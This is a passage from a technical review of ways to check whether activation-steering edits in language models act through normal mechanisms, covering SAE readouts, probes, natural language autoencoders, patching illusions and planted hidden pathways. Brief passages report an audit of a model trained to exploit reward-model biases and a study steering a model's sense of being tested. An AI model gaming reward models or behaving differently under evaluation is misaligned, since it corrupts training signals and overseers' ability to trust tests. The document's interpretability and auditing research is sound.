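where ĥ is the reconstruction and μ is the mean of natural activations. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than always returning the mean. The experimenter should compute the value for the edited and unedited runs with the same denominator. Otherwise the edit could raise the denominator and hide an increase in the error.

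Some error is normal, and it may be high even before any edit. Mayne and colleagues used an SAE from a collection trained mostly on the base version of Gemma, but applied it to the chat version. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did the same with two of their three models. A rise in error relative to the unedited run is therefore more informative than the error itself. A rise under all the comparison vectors would suggest that the SAE works poorly for edits of this size in general.

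The total error can look acceptable even when the SAE misses the edit, because the edit may be small compared with the activation. A more direct check asks how much of the change the features account for. With δ = h′ − h for the change at the layer where the SAE reads, and d_f for each decoder direction, the share they miss is

‖δ − Σ_f Δz_f d_f‖² / ‖δ‖²

If this value is 0.9, the readout leaves out most of what the edit changed, and the omitted part could be what affects the behaviour. Macar and colleagues allow for this by including a separate term for reconstruction error in their formula for dividing the effect of steering among SAE features.

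Low reconstruction error does not show that an activation is natural. Suppose a feature never exceeds 30 on real text and the experimenter clamps it to 200. The encoder is linear above the feature's threshold, so the SAE will probably assign the feature a value near 200 and reconstruct the activation with little extra error. Only a comparison with the feature's natural range would reveal the problem. An SAE can also accurately reconstruct a combination of features that never occur together. Reconstruction error is therefore more useful for detecting unnatural activations than for ruling them out. Some steering methods rely on it more heavily. For example, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) derives a guarantee for steering image models that depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the input.

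### Two possible readouts for the fear vector

Suppose the experimenter adds the invented fear vector at norm 16 to layer 12 and reads a fear feature at layer 16, on the last token of each gambling prompt. The table shows two possible sets of results. Values are medians over prompts, and the natural range is the 5th to 95th percentile of the feature's values on frightening text.

| Measurement | Result A | Result B |
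|---|---|---|
| Fear feature without the vector | 1 | 1 |
| Fear feature with the vector | 17 | 41 |
| Value if the layers in between ignored the vector | 6 | 39 |
| Natural range on frightening text | 2 to 22 | 2 to 22 |
| Largest rise among 200 random vectors | 3 | 9 |
| Unrelated concept vectors with at least as large a rise | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Variance unexplained, without and with the vector | 0.20, 0.22 | 0.20, 0.48 |

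In result A, the fear feature rises from 1 to 17, a larger rise than under any comparison vector. The new value is near the top of the natural range, which is unsurprising because the edit goes four times as far along the fear direction as the frightening sentences did. The vector alone would have taken the feature only to 6, so most of the rise came from the layers in between. The SAE reconstructs the edited activations nearly as well as the unedited ones. The experimenter can reasonably say that the edit activates something that frightening text also activates.

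In result B, the feature rises by 40 and reaches 41, almost twice the top of its natural range. Nearly all of the rise comes directly from the steering vector, which is still present in the residual stream. The SAE now leaves about half the variance unexplained, so the feature's value may not mean what it does on ordinary text. Vectors for six of the 20 unrelated concepts also raise the feature at least as much, although none of the random vectors comes close.

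Result A would still not show that the fear feature makes the model decline gambles. In the invented experiment, six unrelated concept vectors made the model decline gambles at least as often as the fear vector did. If they did so without raising the fear feature, the model can decline that often without a rise in the feature, and the rise under the fear vector may be incidental.

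## Side effects, mislabelled features and other readouts

In result A, the fear feature rises to 17, a larger rise than under any comparison vector. But the feature's label may not describe its effect, and the edit will also have changed other features.

### What a label leaves out

People label a feature based on the texts that activate it, so the label describes what its encoder weights detect. Steering uses the feature's decoder direction, which can represent something different. For example, steering with a month feature made a model write years.

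A concept can also be spread over many features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for the features behind Gemma-2-2B's knowledge of which country a city is in. Their method searches for a small set of features whose values, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts such as the city's language. From dictionaries of about 65,000 features, it selected between 2,828 and 12,900, depending on the type of SAE. Many of these probably concern only a few places, since 40% to 59% were active on fewer than eight test prompts. If fear is similarly spread out, the feature in result A might represent physical danger, while a different feature, for losing money, makes the model turn down gambles.

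An SAE sometimes has no feature for the concept being studied. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Using an SAE trained on generic text, the agents found features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. A readout from that SAE could show the chocolate feature becoming more active but not the motive behind it.

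### Predicting side effects before steering

In June 2026, Duan measured how widely steering with one feature disturbs the rest of the model, and whether one could predict this without steering. Duan gave each of the 300 edits per model a strength of 1. The test texts included some where the feature was strongly active, some where it was weak or silent, and some chosen at random. If Δℓ_i is the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary on text i, the effect stability of a feature is

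stability = mean_i |cos(Δℓ_i, mean Δℓ)|

This is 1 if steering always shifts the logits along the same line. A signed version omits the absolute value, so that opposite shifts count against each other. Collateral spread uses a fixed panel of frequently active features at a later layer and counts how many change by more than 0.05:

collateral = mean number of features moved / mean ‖Δℓ_i‖

Duan then predicted these measures from statistics available before steering, including how closely other decoder directions cluster around the feature's own, how many features are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction projects onto the vocabulary. Duan ranked new features by predicted cleanliness and steered with the highest- and lowest-ranked on new text. The table's correlations are between predicted and measured ranks, and its last two columns compare the features predicted to be clean with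 those predicted to be messy.

| Model | Correlation, signed stability | Correlation, features moved | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174, 0.214 | 0.43, 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.21, 0.28 |

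How often a feature fires was a much worse predictor, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.14. Five of the eight differences between clean and messy features were statistically significant: stability and collateral in GPT-2, stability in Pythia, and collateral in Gemma and Llama. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, but projection onto the vocabulary best predicted collateral in Pythia and Llama, so a rule learned on one model may not transfer to another.

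Screening reduces side effects but doesn't remove them. In GPT-2, edits to features predicted to be clean still moved 12 panel features on average, compared with 15 for those predicted to be messy. These counts are probably too low for the invented experiment, because the panel leaves out rarely active features and the invented vector is 16 times as long as Duan's edits. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean no longer had significantly fewer side effects. An experimenter therefore has to measure the side effects of the actual edit.

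The low stability in the two larger models, Gemma and Llama, is another reason for caution. In Gemma, signed stability on the 256 fresh texts was between 0.07 and 0.10, while 256 unrelated directions would score about 0.06. Duan steered Pythia with one layer left to run, GPT-2 with four, Gemma with 13 and Llama with 15. This may partly explain why stability was lower in the larger models, since more layers could turn the same intervention into different outputs.

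### Few features have one consistent effect

In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues studied consistency by removing features instead of adding them. They ran Gemma-2-2B from the SAE's reconstruction of its layer-12 activation, once with feature j and once without it, on up to 64 texts where the feature was active:

Δ_j = logits without feature j − logits with feature j

Both runs started from the SAE's reconstruction, so its error did not count as an effect of the feature. The researchers scaled each change to length one and averaged the cosines over all pairs of texts. They counted a feature as having one consistent direction of effect if this average was at least 0.80. They also tested whether the changes lay within a few dimensions.

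The comparison was between "value-like" and "pointer-like" features. The value-like features were those involved in naming a city's country. The pointer-like features were those active on at least 90% of prompts in tasks that depend on the context, such as finding an earlier sequence of random words and copying the word that followed it.

| Group | SAE type | Features tested | One consistent direction | Some low-dimensional structure |
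|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like | TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |
| Pointer-like | All three | 239 | 3 | 3 |

Among the value-like features, only 25 of 10,632 had one consistent direction, or about one in 425. Nearly all the features outside the last two columns had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns. (The pointer-like total counts a feature again for each task that selected it.)

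The features still matter. Removing nine pointer-like features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps with copying should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits has to vary. Similarly, a state of fear should favour "No" when the model is asked whether to take a gamble and "Yes" when it is asked whether to keep the sure sum. An inconsistent effect on the vocabulary is therefore not evidence against an internal state.

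Hoang and colleagues' result is evidence against assuming that a feature which promotes refusal in one setting will do so in another. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the fear feature's effect on the gambling prompts, using the logit difference between the two answers. Hoang and colleagues removed features only where they were already active, whereas the invented vector raises the fear feature on prompts where it was nearly inactive, so its effect there could also differ.

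### Reversing the off-target changes

The experimenter can test whether other features caused the refusals by undoing their changes while leaving the steering vector in place:

1. On half of the gambling prompts, rank the features at layer 16 by |Δz_f|·‖d_f‖, the length of the change that each contributes to the stream. Leave out the fear feature and any others assigned to fear beforehand.
2. Call the top 20 features the set S, and look up their labels.
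3. On the other half of the prompts, run the edited model, but at layer 16 subtract the changes in S: h″ = h′ − Σ_{f∈S} Δz_f d_f
4. Let the model finish, and measure the share of gambles it declines.
5. Repeat with random sets of other features whose changes have a similar total length, and with the fear feature alone.

Everything outside S keeps its edited value, including the part of the activation that the SAE cannot reconstruct. Hoang and colleagues also preserved that part when they removed their nine features. Macar and colleagues ran a similar test in their study of injected thoughts. When they restored the gate features to their unsteered values, most of the detections disappeared.

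Without the vector, the invented model declines 30% of gambles. Two possible sets of results with it are:

| Changes reversed at layer 16 | Result C | Result D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% |
| 20 largest off-target changes | 52% | 33% |
| Fear feature only | 36% | 54% |
| Random sets of similar size, on average | 54% | 54% |

In result C, most of the effect depends on the fear feature. In result D, most of it depends on the 20 other features. If their labels concern negation or short answers, "fear" is probably the wrong name for the cause. If their labels concern danger and loss, these features may be part of how fear normally works in this model, and the experimenter should check whether frightening text also changes their activation.

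Reversal can remove more than intended because feature directions overlap. Suppose an off-target feature's decoder direction and the fear feature's encoder direction are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting 10 units of the decoder direction then lowers the fear feature's input by 5. The experimenter should therefore encode h″ and confirm that the fear feature is still near 17.

Reversal can also remove too little, because the steering vector remains in the stream and later layers may recompute the features in S from it. Attention can also bring back their effects from earlier tokens. If the model still refuses, it is worth reversing the changes at several later layers and at every edited token before concluding that those features don't matter.

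The cause may also lie outside the dictionary. To test this, the experimenter can restore only the reconstruction error to its unedited value:

h″ = h′ − [(h′ − ĥ′) − (h − ĥ)]

If this brings refusals back to 30%, the effect depends on something the SAE did not represent, so a list of its features cannot explain the effect.

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a single score, w·h + b, from weights trained to separate, say, frightening text from neutral text. It doesn't depend on an SAE's dictionary, and it takes little enough compute to run on every token. But reading it at the edited layer is as circular as reading an SAE there. The score also has no upper limit, so the invented edit, which goes four times as far along the fear direction as frightening text does, could raise it about four times as much. The probe would then classify the activation as fear with near certainty, even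 though such an extreme score is a sign that the edit is too large.

Zhao spread a persona vector over several layers, checked it with concept readouts, and separated the vector's direct contribution from the model's response. At the injection layer, adding the vector arithmetically to the unedited activation gave 123% of the measured shift, which Zhao interprets as the model slightly counteracting the vector. Five layers later, Zhao attributes the entire shift to the model's own computation. That seems too strong, because the vector is still in the residual stream there, even if its direct contribution is small.

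### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in words. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, and the reconstructor turns that description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed activation close to the original. The trained NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

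NLA descriptions are not limited to a fixed dictionary. In the audit of the Haiku model, NLAs trained on generic text produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias, which the SAE had missed. However, these NLAs began as copies of the audited model, so some of their output may have come from that model's knowledge and not from the activation.

NLAs also produce false descriptions. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. On ordinary prompts, a reader can check a description against the text. That check is much less useful for an edited activation, because the added concept need not appear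 in the prompt. If the description mentions a horror story, the verbaliser may only be inferring where such activations usually occur. The NLA also rescales every activation to length one before reading it, so it cannot detect an abnormal norm.

In one experiment, researchers steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from representing that it was being tested, using vectors with a strength of a tenth of the average activation norm at the model's middle layer. On all six evaluations, the NLA's descriptions mentioned a test more often with steering in one direction and less often with steering in the other. This is a reasonable check on the NLA, but it is weaker evidence about the steering, because the researchers added vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads.

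An NLA can also be used for a causal test, in which the experimenter edits a description, reconstructs an activation from each version, and steers with the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering vector that made odd answers more common and worked better than a random vector. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate through the public interface.

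Other models trained to read activations answer questions about them, but a question such as "Is the model afraid?" encourages the reader model to guess a plausible answer. When researchers trained such models, small changes in wording changed the scores by up to 10%. Like an NLA, the decoder in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) receives no question, so it lacks that cue.

### Text written to match a direction

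Another approach looks for text that produces a given direction. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write such text. For a direction v and a text x, its reward during training was based on

s(v, x) = max_t cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model and computing the cosine, which is not possible with a verbal description.

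In the main test, published in November 2026, another language model had to pick the concept behind a steering vector from ten candidates. For difference-of-means vectors, it was right 95.8% of the time after reading eight of the generated texts, 92.8% with NLA descriptions, and 61.4% with the best matches from 10 million tokens of web text. It was right only 85.6% of the time when it read text from a model steered with the vector. At the steering strength used, some vectors evidently pointed towards texts about a concept without making the model write recognisably about it. Correctly naming a vector's concept is therefore not enough to show what the vector does.

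The method could still expose a confound. If the texts for the invented fear vector were mostly about deadlines, and a forward pass confirmed that the texts matched the vector well, urgency would be a better label than fear. But the texts may show only part of what a direction responds to. Descriptions of SAE features written from such texts identified 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on web text. With eight attempts per feature, the method failed to activate about 11% of SAE features. It failed for 29% of features for lists and tables but only 0.1% of features for topics.

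Cosine also ignores length, so the edits of norm 16 and 160 along the same vector would get the same texts. One could instead supply the whole edited activation and measure how closely the best text matches it. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtracted the mean activation, the best of 64 texts reached an average cosine of 0.87 with natural activations. A much lower value for the edited activation would suggest it is off-distribution. If the mean were not subtracted, this test would barely detect the invented edit, because the edited activation keeps a cosine of about 0.98 with the original.

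### Why agreement between readouts counts for less

Suppose a probe, an SAE feature, an NLA and a set of generated texts all indicate fear in the steered model. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four methods learned from natural activations of the same model. On natural text, the vector's direction correlates with frightening content, so each method will tend to associate it with fear. None of them learned how later layers respond to an edit. If frightening text is also usually urgent, all four may fail to distinguish fear from urgency.

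Suppose, for illustration, that each of four readouts indicates fear in 90% of cases where later layers treat the edit as fear, and in 80% of cases where they do not. If the readouts' errors are independent, all four indicating fear multiplies the odds that later layers treat the edit as fear by (0.9/0.8)⁴, or about 1.6. If the readouts always make the same errors, it multiplies the odds by only 1.125, the same as a single readout.

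Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and SAE features, but the concern here is errors on edited activations. Different readouts may also miss the same features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that some features are hard for any method that receives a single direction, because the direction doesn't determine the context in which the feature fires. They expect NLAs to struggle with many of the features their own method failed to activate.

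Agreement among the readouts is stronger evidence if the experimenter first trains or tests them on text where only one of the rival concepts is present, such as calm descriptions of danger and urgent messages about harmless things. The experimenter should also apply the readouts while steering with the comparison vectors. If all four indicate fear under the fear vector but not under the six unrelated vectors that produced at least as many refusals, they may be detecting the edit correctly without identifying what makes the model refuse.

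## Testing whether the effect runs through a pathway the model normally uses

Readouts describe an edited activation, but its effect on the answer depends on the layers that follow. Those layers may process the invented fear vector as they would process frightening text. They may also contain a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive on ordinary inputs but can be activated by an edit. If that pathway makes declining more likely, the experimenter gets the expected result for a reason unrelated to why the unedited model declines gambles.

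This can happen in an ordinary network. Many neurons output almost nothing until their input passes a threshold. Training only shapes how the network responds to activations that training text produces, so it doesn't constrain what a neuron contributes when an edit pushes it further than text ever does. The neuron's output weights still make some tokens more likely than others, and among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will raise the probability of whichever answer the experimenter expects.

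### The subspace-patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can create a similar effect even without thresholds. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, which the paper calls a disconnected direction, differs between prompts, but no later computation uses it. The second, a dormant direction, can change the answer but is zero on every prompt. The model gets its answer from elsewhere in the network.

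Let prompt A give the activation (−2, 0) and prompt B give (2, 0). A patch from A into B along a direction v of length one replaces only the component along v:

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

| Direction patched | Patched activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (−2, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate only | (2, 0) | None |
| Both coordinates | (−2, 0) | None |
| Diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −2) | Can change it |

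The two prompts differ by −2√2 along the diagonal, and multiplying this by v gives a shift of (−2, −2). The prompts differ only in the disconnected coordinate, but the shift changes the dormant coordinate by half that difference. For a direction at an angle θ to the first axis, the dormant coordinate moves by the original difference times cos θ sin θ. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the most effective direction will tend to find an equal mixture of the two coordinates.

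Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", partly by tracking which position the repeated name came in. Earlier work had found that the MLP at layer 8 contributed little to this, but distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction in that MLP's hidden activations along which patching removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names. When the researchers took out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, patching removed 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They also found a direction with an even larger effect after giving the MLP random weights, so the effect seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network rather than on what it learned.

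A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it reversed the model's average preference between the names, as did patching the whole activation. The result changed little when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that does not affect the relevant attention heads. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers compute at a token position has to pass through it.

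### The reply and what remained in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They examined a small network from Makelov et al. that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the input to the output, but patching along the diagonal of the first two units has exactly the same effect as patching the third.

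Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as genuine and the diagonal as illusory. Their test removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and checks whether patching still works. When Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit, only 20% of the effect remained, so the test rejects the direction it should accept. The diagonal keeps 40%. These figures depend on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If one rescales it to length one, both directions keep their full effect. Either way, the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network.

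Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as failing to find any structure. They point out that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would drop by about half, but the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components usually share a task, so one that consistently removes half the difference matters even if it can't change the answer on its own. Their defence of the measure is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents.

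Wu and colleagues accept that such directions will be common, but they consider them a fact about the geometry of representations. For example, the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and patching along the diagonal would separate them. Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely. Their argument implies that every MLP between two communicating parts of the model has such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

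Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues as an author of the conference version (2024). That version kept the word "illusion" but added that the effect seemed strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The disagreement was hard to resolve because nobody knew the true mechanism in the language models they studied.

### Planting pathways to create known answers

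Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026) got around this problem by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models. They used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

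A planted unit reads the normalised input x̃ to an MLP two or four layers after the edit, at the final token. With u for a direction of length one, its output is

a = max(0, u·x̃ − b)

The threshold b is the highest value of u·x̃ on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations, so the unit does not fire on those prompts and the unedited model answers them as before. Suppose the highest value is 5, the standard deviation is 1, and the margin is 0.5 standard deviations. The unit then fires only when an edit pushes u·x̃ past 5.5, and at 6.5 it changes the logit difference by about 3.

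Each configuration had 24 planted units. Half read directions in which activations vary a lot, so an edit could trigger them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half read directions in which activations barely vary. The pathways came in four families:

| Family | Where the units send their output | What is unusual when they fire |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Straight to the residual stream | New units become active |
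| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron can leave its natural range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Individual neurons can leave their ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | Only the combination of values |

Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they could label every intervention. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the intended answer with the pathways on but the opposite answer with them off. They call it pathway-dominated if the planted units supply more than half of its logit difference.

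### Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges

Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) is Liu and Chen's test for models in which nobody knows where the pathways are:

1. Run the unedited model on natural prompts. For each answer separately, record the range of every MLP neuron after the edited layer, at the final token, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Run the edited model and record its answer and its logit difference, LD.
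3. Run the edited model again, but move any neuron outside the range for that answer back to the nearest end of the range. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the effects of the earlier clamping.
4. Record the new logit difference, LD_clamped, and compute

HPC = max(0, sign(LD)·(LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD| on natural prompts

If natural prompts typically have a logit difference of 4, and clamping reduces the edited model's logit difference from 5 to 1, HPC is 1. The out-of-range activity then adds as much to the logit difference as a natural prompt typically produces in total. If an edit doesn't affect later layers, HPC is zero, however far the edit is from natural activations.

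For silent pathways the test is nearly circular, because clamping the new units to zero is almost the same as switching them off, which is how Liu and Chen defined "silent". The test also suits the hijack and distributed families, since they can push single neurons out of range. In-range pathways are harder to test, so Liu and Chen tried a second version for them that projects each layer's activity onto the flat surface through its 30 nearest natural neighbours before clamping. This can remove unusual combinations of values as well as unusual individual values.

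### Distance at the edit site is a poor verdict

The main comparison covers only interventions that gave the intended answer. It is scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success through the wrong mechanism ranks above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the table, "visible" combines the silent, hijack and distributed families, and "distance" is the local principal-component residual at the edited site.

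| Model and task | Distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
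| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and the local residual scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all four families. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded through the model's own computation. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while changing it through the model's own computation often takes a larger edit. That seems plausible, but it may depend on their design, because they set the thresholds just above the natural maximum. A real hidden pathway could be harder to activate, so these scores don't justify trusting distant edits more.

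Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82, and so was the practical test that Grant and colleagues proposed, with scores from 0.23 to 0.87. Distance was more useful when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and looked for pathway-dominated ones, with nearest-neighbour scores usually between 0.65 and 0.80. Experimenters can therefore use distance as a warning that an edit might activate something unusual, but not to decide whether a successful edit worked through a pathway the model normally uses.

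Range clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the visible families and much lower on most in-range ones. Projection helped in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but no method was reliable for gender in Qwen. All these figures are averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions for gender in GPT-2, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on the visible families. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware also lowered its clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76, so small differences between rows of the table mean little.

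### Optimised edits that use the planted pathways

DAS often found the planted pathways without being directed to them. Its training rewards only the intended answer, so gradient descent does not favour the model's normal route over a shortcut. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, where the natural signal was stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen.

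These edits were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended searching. That advice helps avoid disconnected directions inside an MLP, but an edit to the residual stream can still act through a pathway in a later layer that the model doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which activations varied most, along with the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On gender it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases with visible pathways, mostly through those pathways. A researcher who didn't know about them might have concluded that the model stored gender in the remaining directions too.

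In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers largely solved the problem for ordinary DAS. On gender, the pathway-dominated share of successes fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve the problem for the restricted version, because that search cannot use the natural mechanism. At least 92% of its remaining successes with visible pathways were still pathway-dominated.

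### Candidates in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how common hidden pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore applied HPC to the same models without any planted units, and added the task of predicting the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. For full patches, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, the rate of successful interventions with an HPC above 1 was at most 0.8% for every model and task.

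Restricted DAS also appeared to use normal pathways in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded 2,232 times with only the main direction of variation and the ordinary DAS direction excluded, and none of those successes had an HPC above 1. This suggests that the genuine signal extends over many directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1 under the same restriction. All of these cases came from edits to the final token at layer 20. They involved normally active neurons that the edit had pushed out of range, not silent ones. Full patches and mean-difference vectors at that site produced no such cases.

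Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because they couldn't switch off a known pathway to check. Clamping can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the estimate of how much the answer depended on out-of-range activity. In models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the visible families but at most 2.6% in the in-range family. The low rates in the other models therefore show that ordinary interventions on these tasks seldom depend on single neurons leaving their ranges, but unnatural combinations of in-range activity could be common without the test detecting them.

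### Applying the test to a fixed steering vector

Some of Liu and Chen's interventions were close to ordinary steering. They added a difference of means multiplied by up to 5, while the invented fear vector is a difference of means multiplied by 4. In the unmodified models, at most 0.2% of the successes with these vectors had an HPC above 1. This makes it less likely that steering with a difference of means works through a hidden pathway on simple two-way choices, at least if such a pathway would push single neurons out of range.

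A difference of means also avoids the two-dimensional version of the illusion. In the earlier example, the two activations differ only in the disconnected coordinate, so adding their difference does not affect the output. But a vector from gradient descent or an SAE decoder can point along the dormant coordinate, and adding it then moves the activation along that coordinate on every prompt. Even a difference of means can push a later neuron past its threshold, as in the small network that Grant and colleagues built.

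Liu and Chen edited one token position and measured one answer. They didn't test vectors added at every token, written answers, emotional states or models larger than 7 billion parameters. They also clamped only MLP neurons at the final token, which could miss much of the effect of a vector added throughout the prompt. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that such a vector worked largely through the values that attention heads carry between positions, as well as through MLPs.

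When HPC is applied to the fear vector, the reference set must also include frightening natural prompts on which the unedited model declines the gamble. HPC compares an edited run with unedited runs that gave the same answer, in this case declining. If the model declined in all of those unedited runs because the odds were poor, neurons that normally respond to frightening text would appear out of range in the edited run, and clamping them would remove the mechanism that the experimenter hopes to find.

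Suppose the experimenter uses such a set, and clamping lowers the share of gambles the model declines under the vector from 55% to 34% but barely changes the unedited model's choices on neutral or frightening prompts. Most of the vector's effect then depends on neuron values that frightening text doesn't produce, so the rise to 55% is poor evidence that fear normally makes this model cautious. If clamping lowers the share only to 53%, the effect doesn't require any of the clamped neurons to leave its natural range, though it could still depend on an unnatural combination of their values or on a route through attention.

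## Testing whether later computation uses the edited value as a state

An edit can change behaviour without setting a state, even when every neuron it works through stays within its natural range. If it does set a state, later steps should use the new value, so the result should depend on which operation comes next. For example, if you alter a chess program's record of the board, each possible move will produce a different position, which you can predict from the rules. The strongest test of an edit therefore uses a task whose rule the experimenter knows, changes a value, varies the next operation, and compares each result with the rule's prediction.

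### A hidden bit with a known update rule

Shih and colleagues built such a task from four moves, Q, T, W and Z. Each state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. Q and W flip the first visible bit, and T and Z flip the second, so counting the moves is enough to find the visible bits. The hidden bit also depends on the order of the moves. The eight states are the elements of a group, and each move multiplies the current state by one of these elements. The researchers used two groups, the quaternion group and the dihedral group.

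Here is a short sequence in the quaternion version, under one way of labelling the states. From (00, 0), Q leads to (10, 0), and then T leads to (11, 1). In the opposite order the same two moves lead to (11, 0). Suppose the model has written (11, 1), and the experimenter edits the activation to represent (11, 0) without changing the written text. The correct next state is then:

| Next move | From the written state, (11, 1) | From the edited state, (11, 0) |
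|---|---|---|
| Q | (01, 0) | (01, 1) |
| W | (01, 1) | (01, 0) |

An edit that merely favoured a hidden bit of 1 would give the predicted answer after Q and the wrong one after W.

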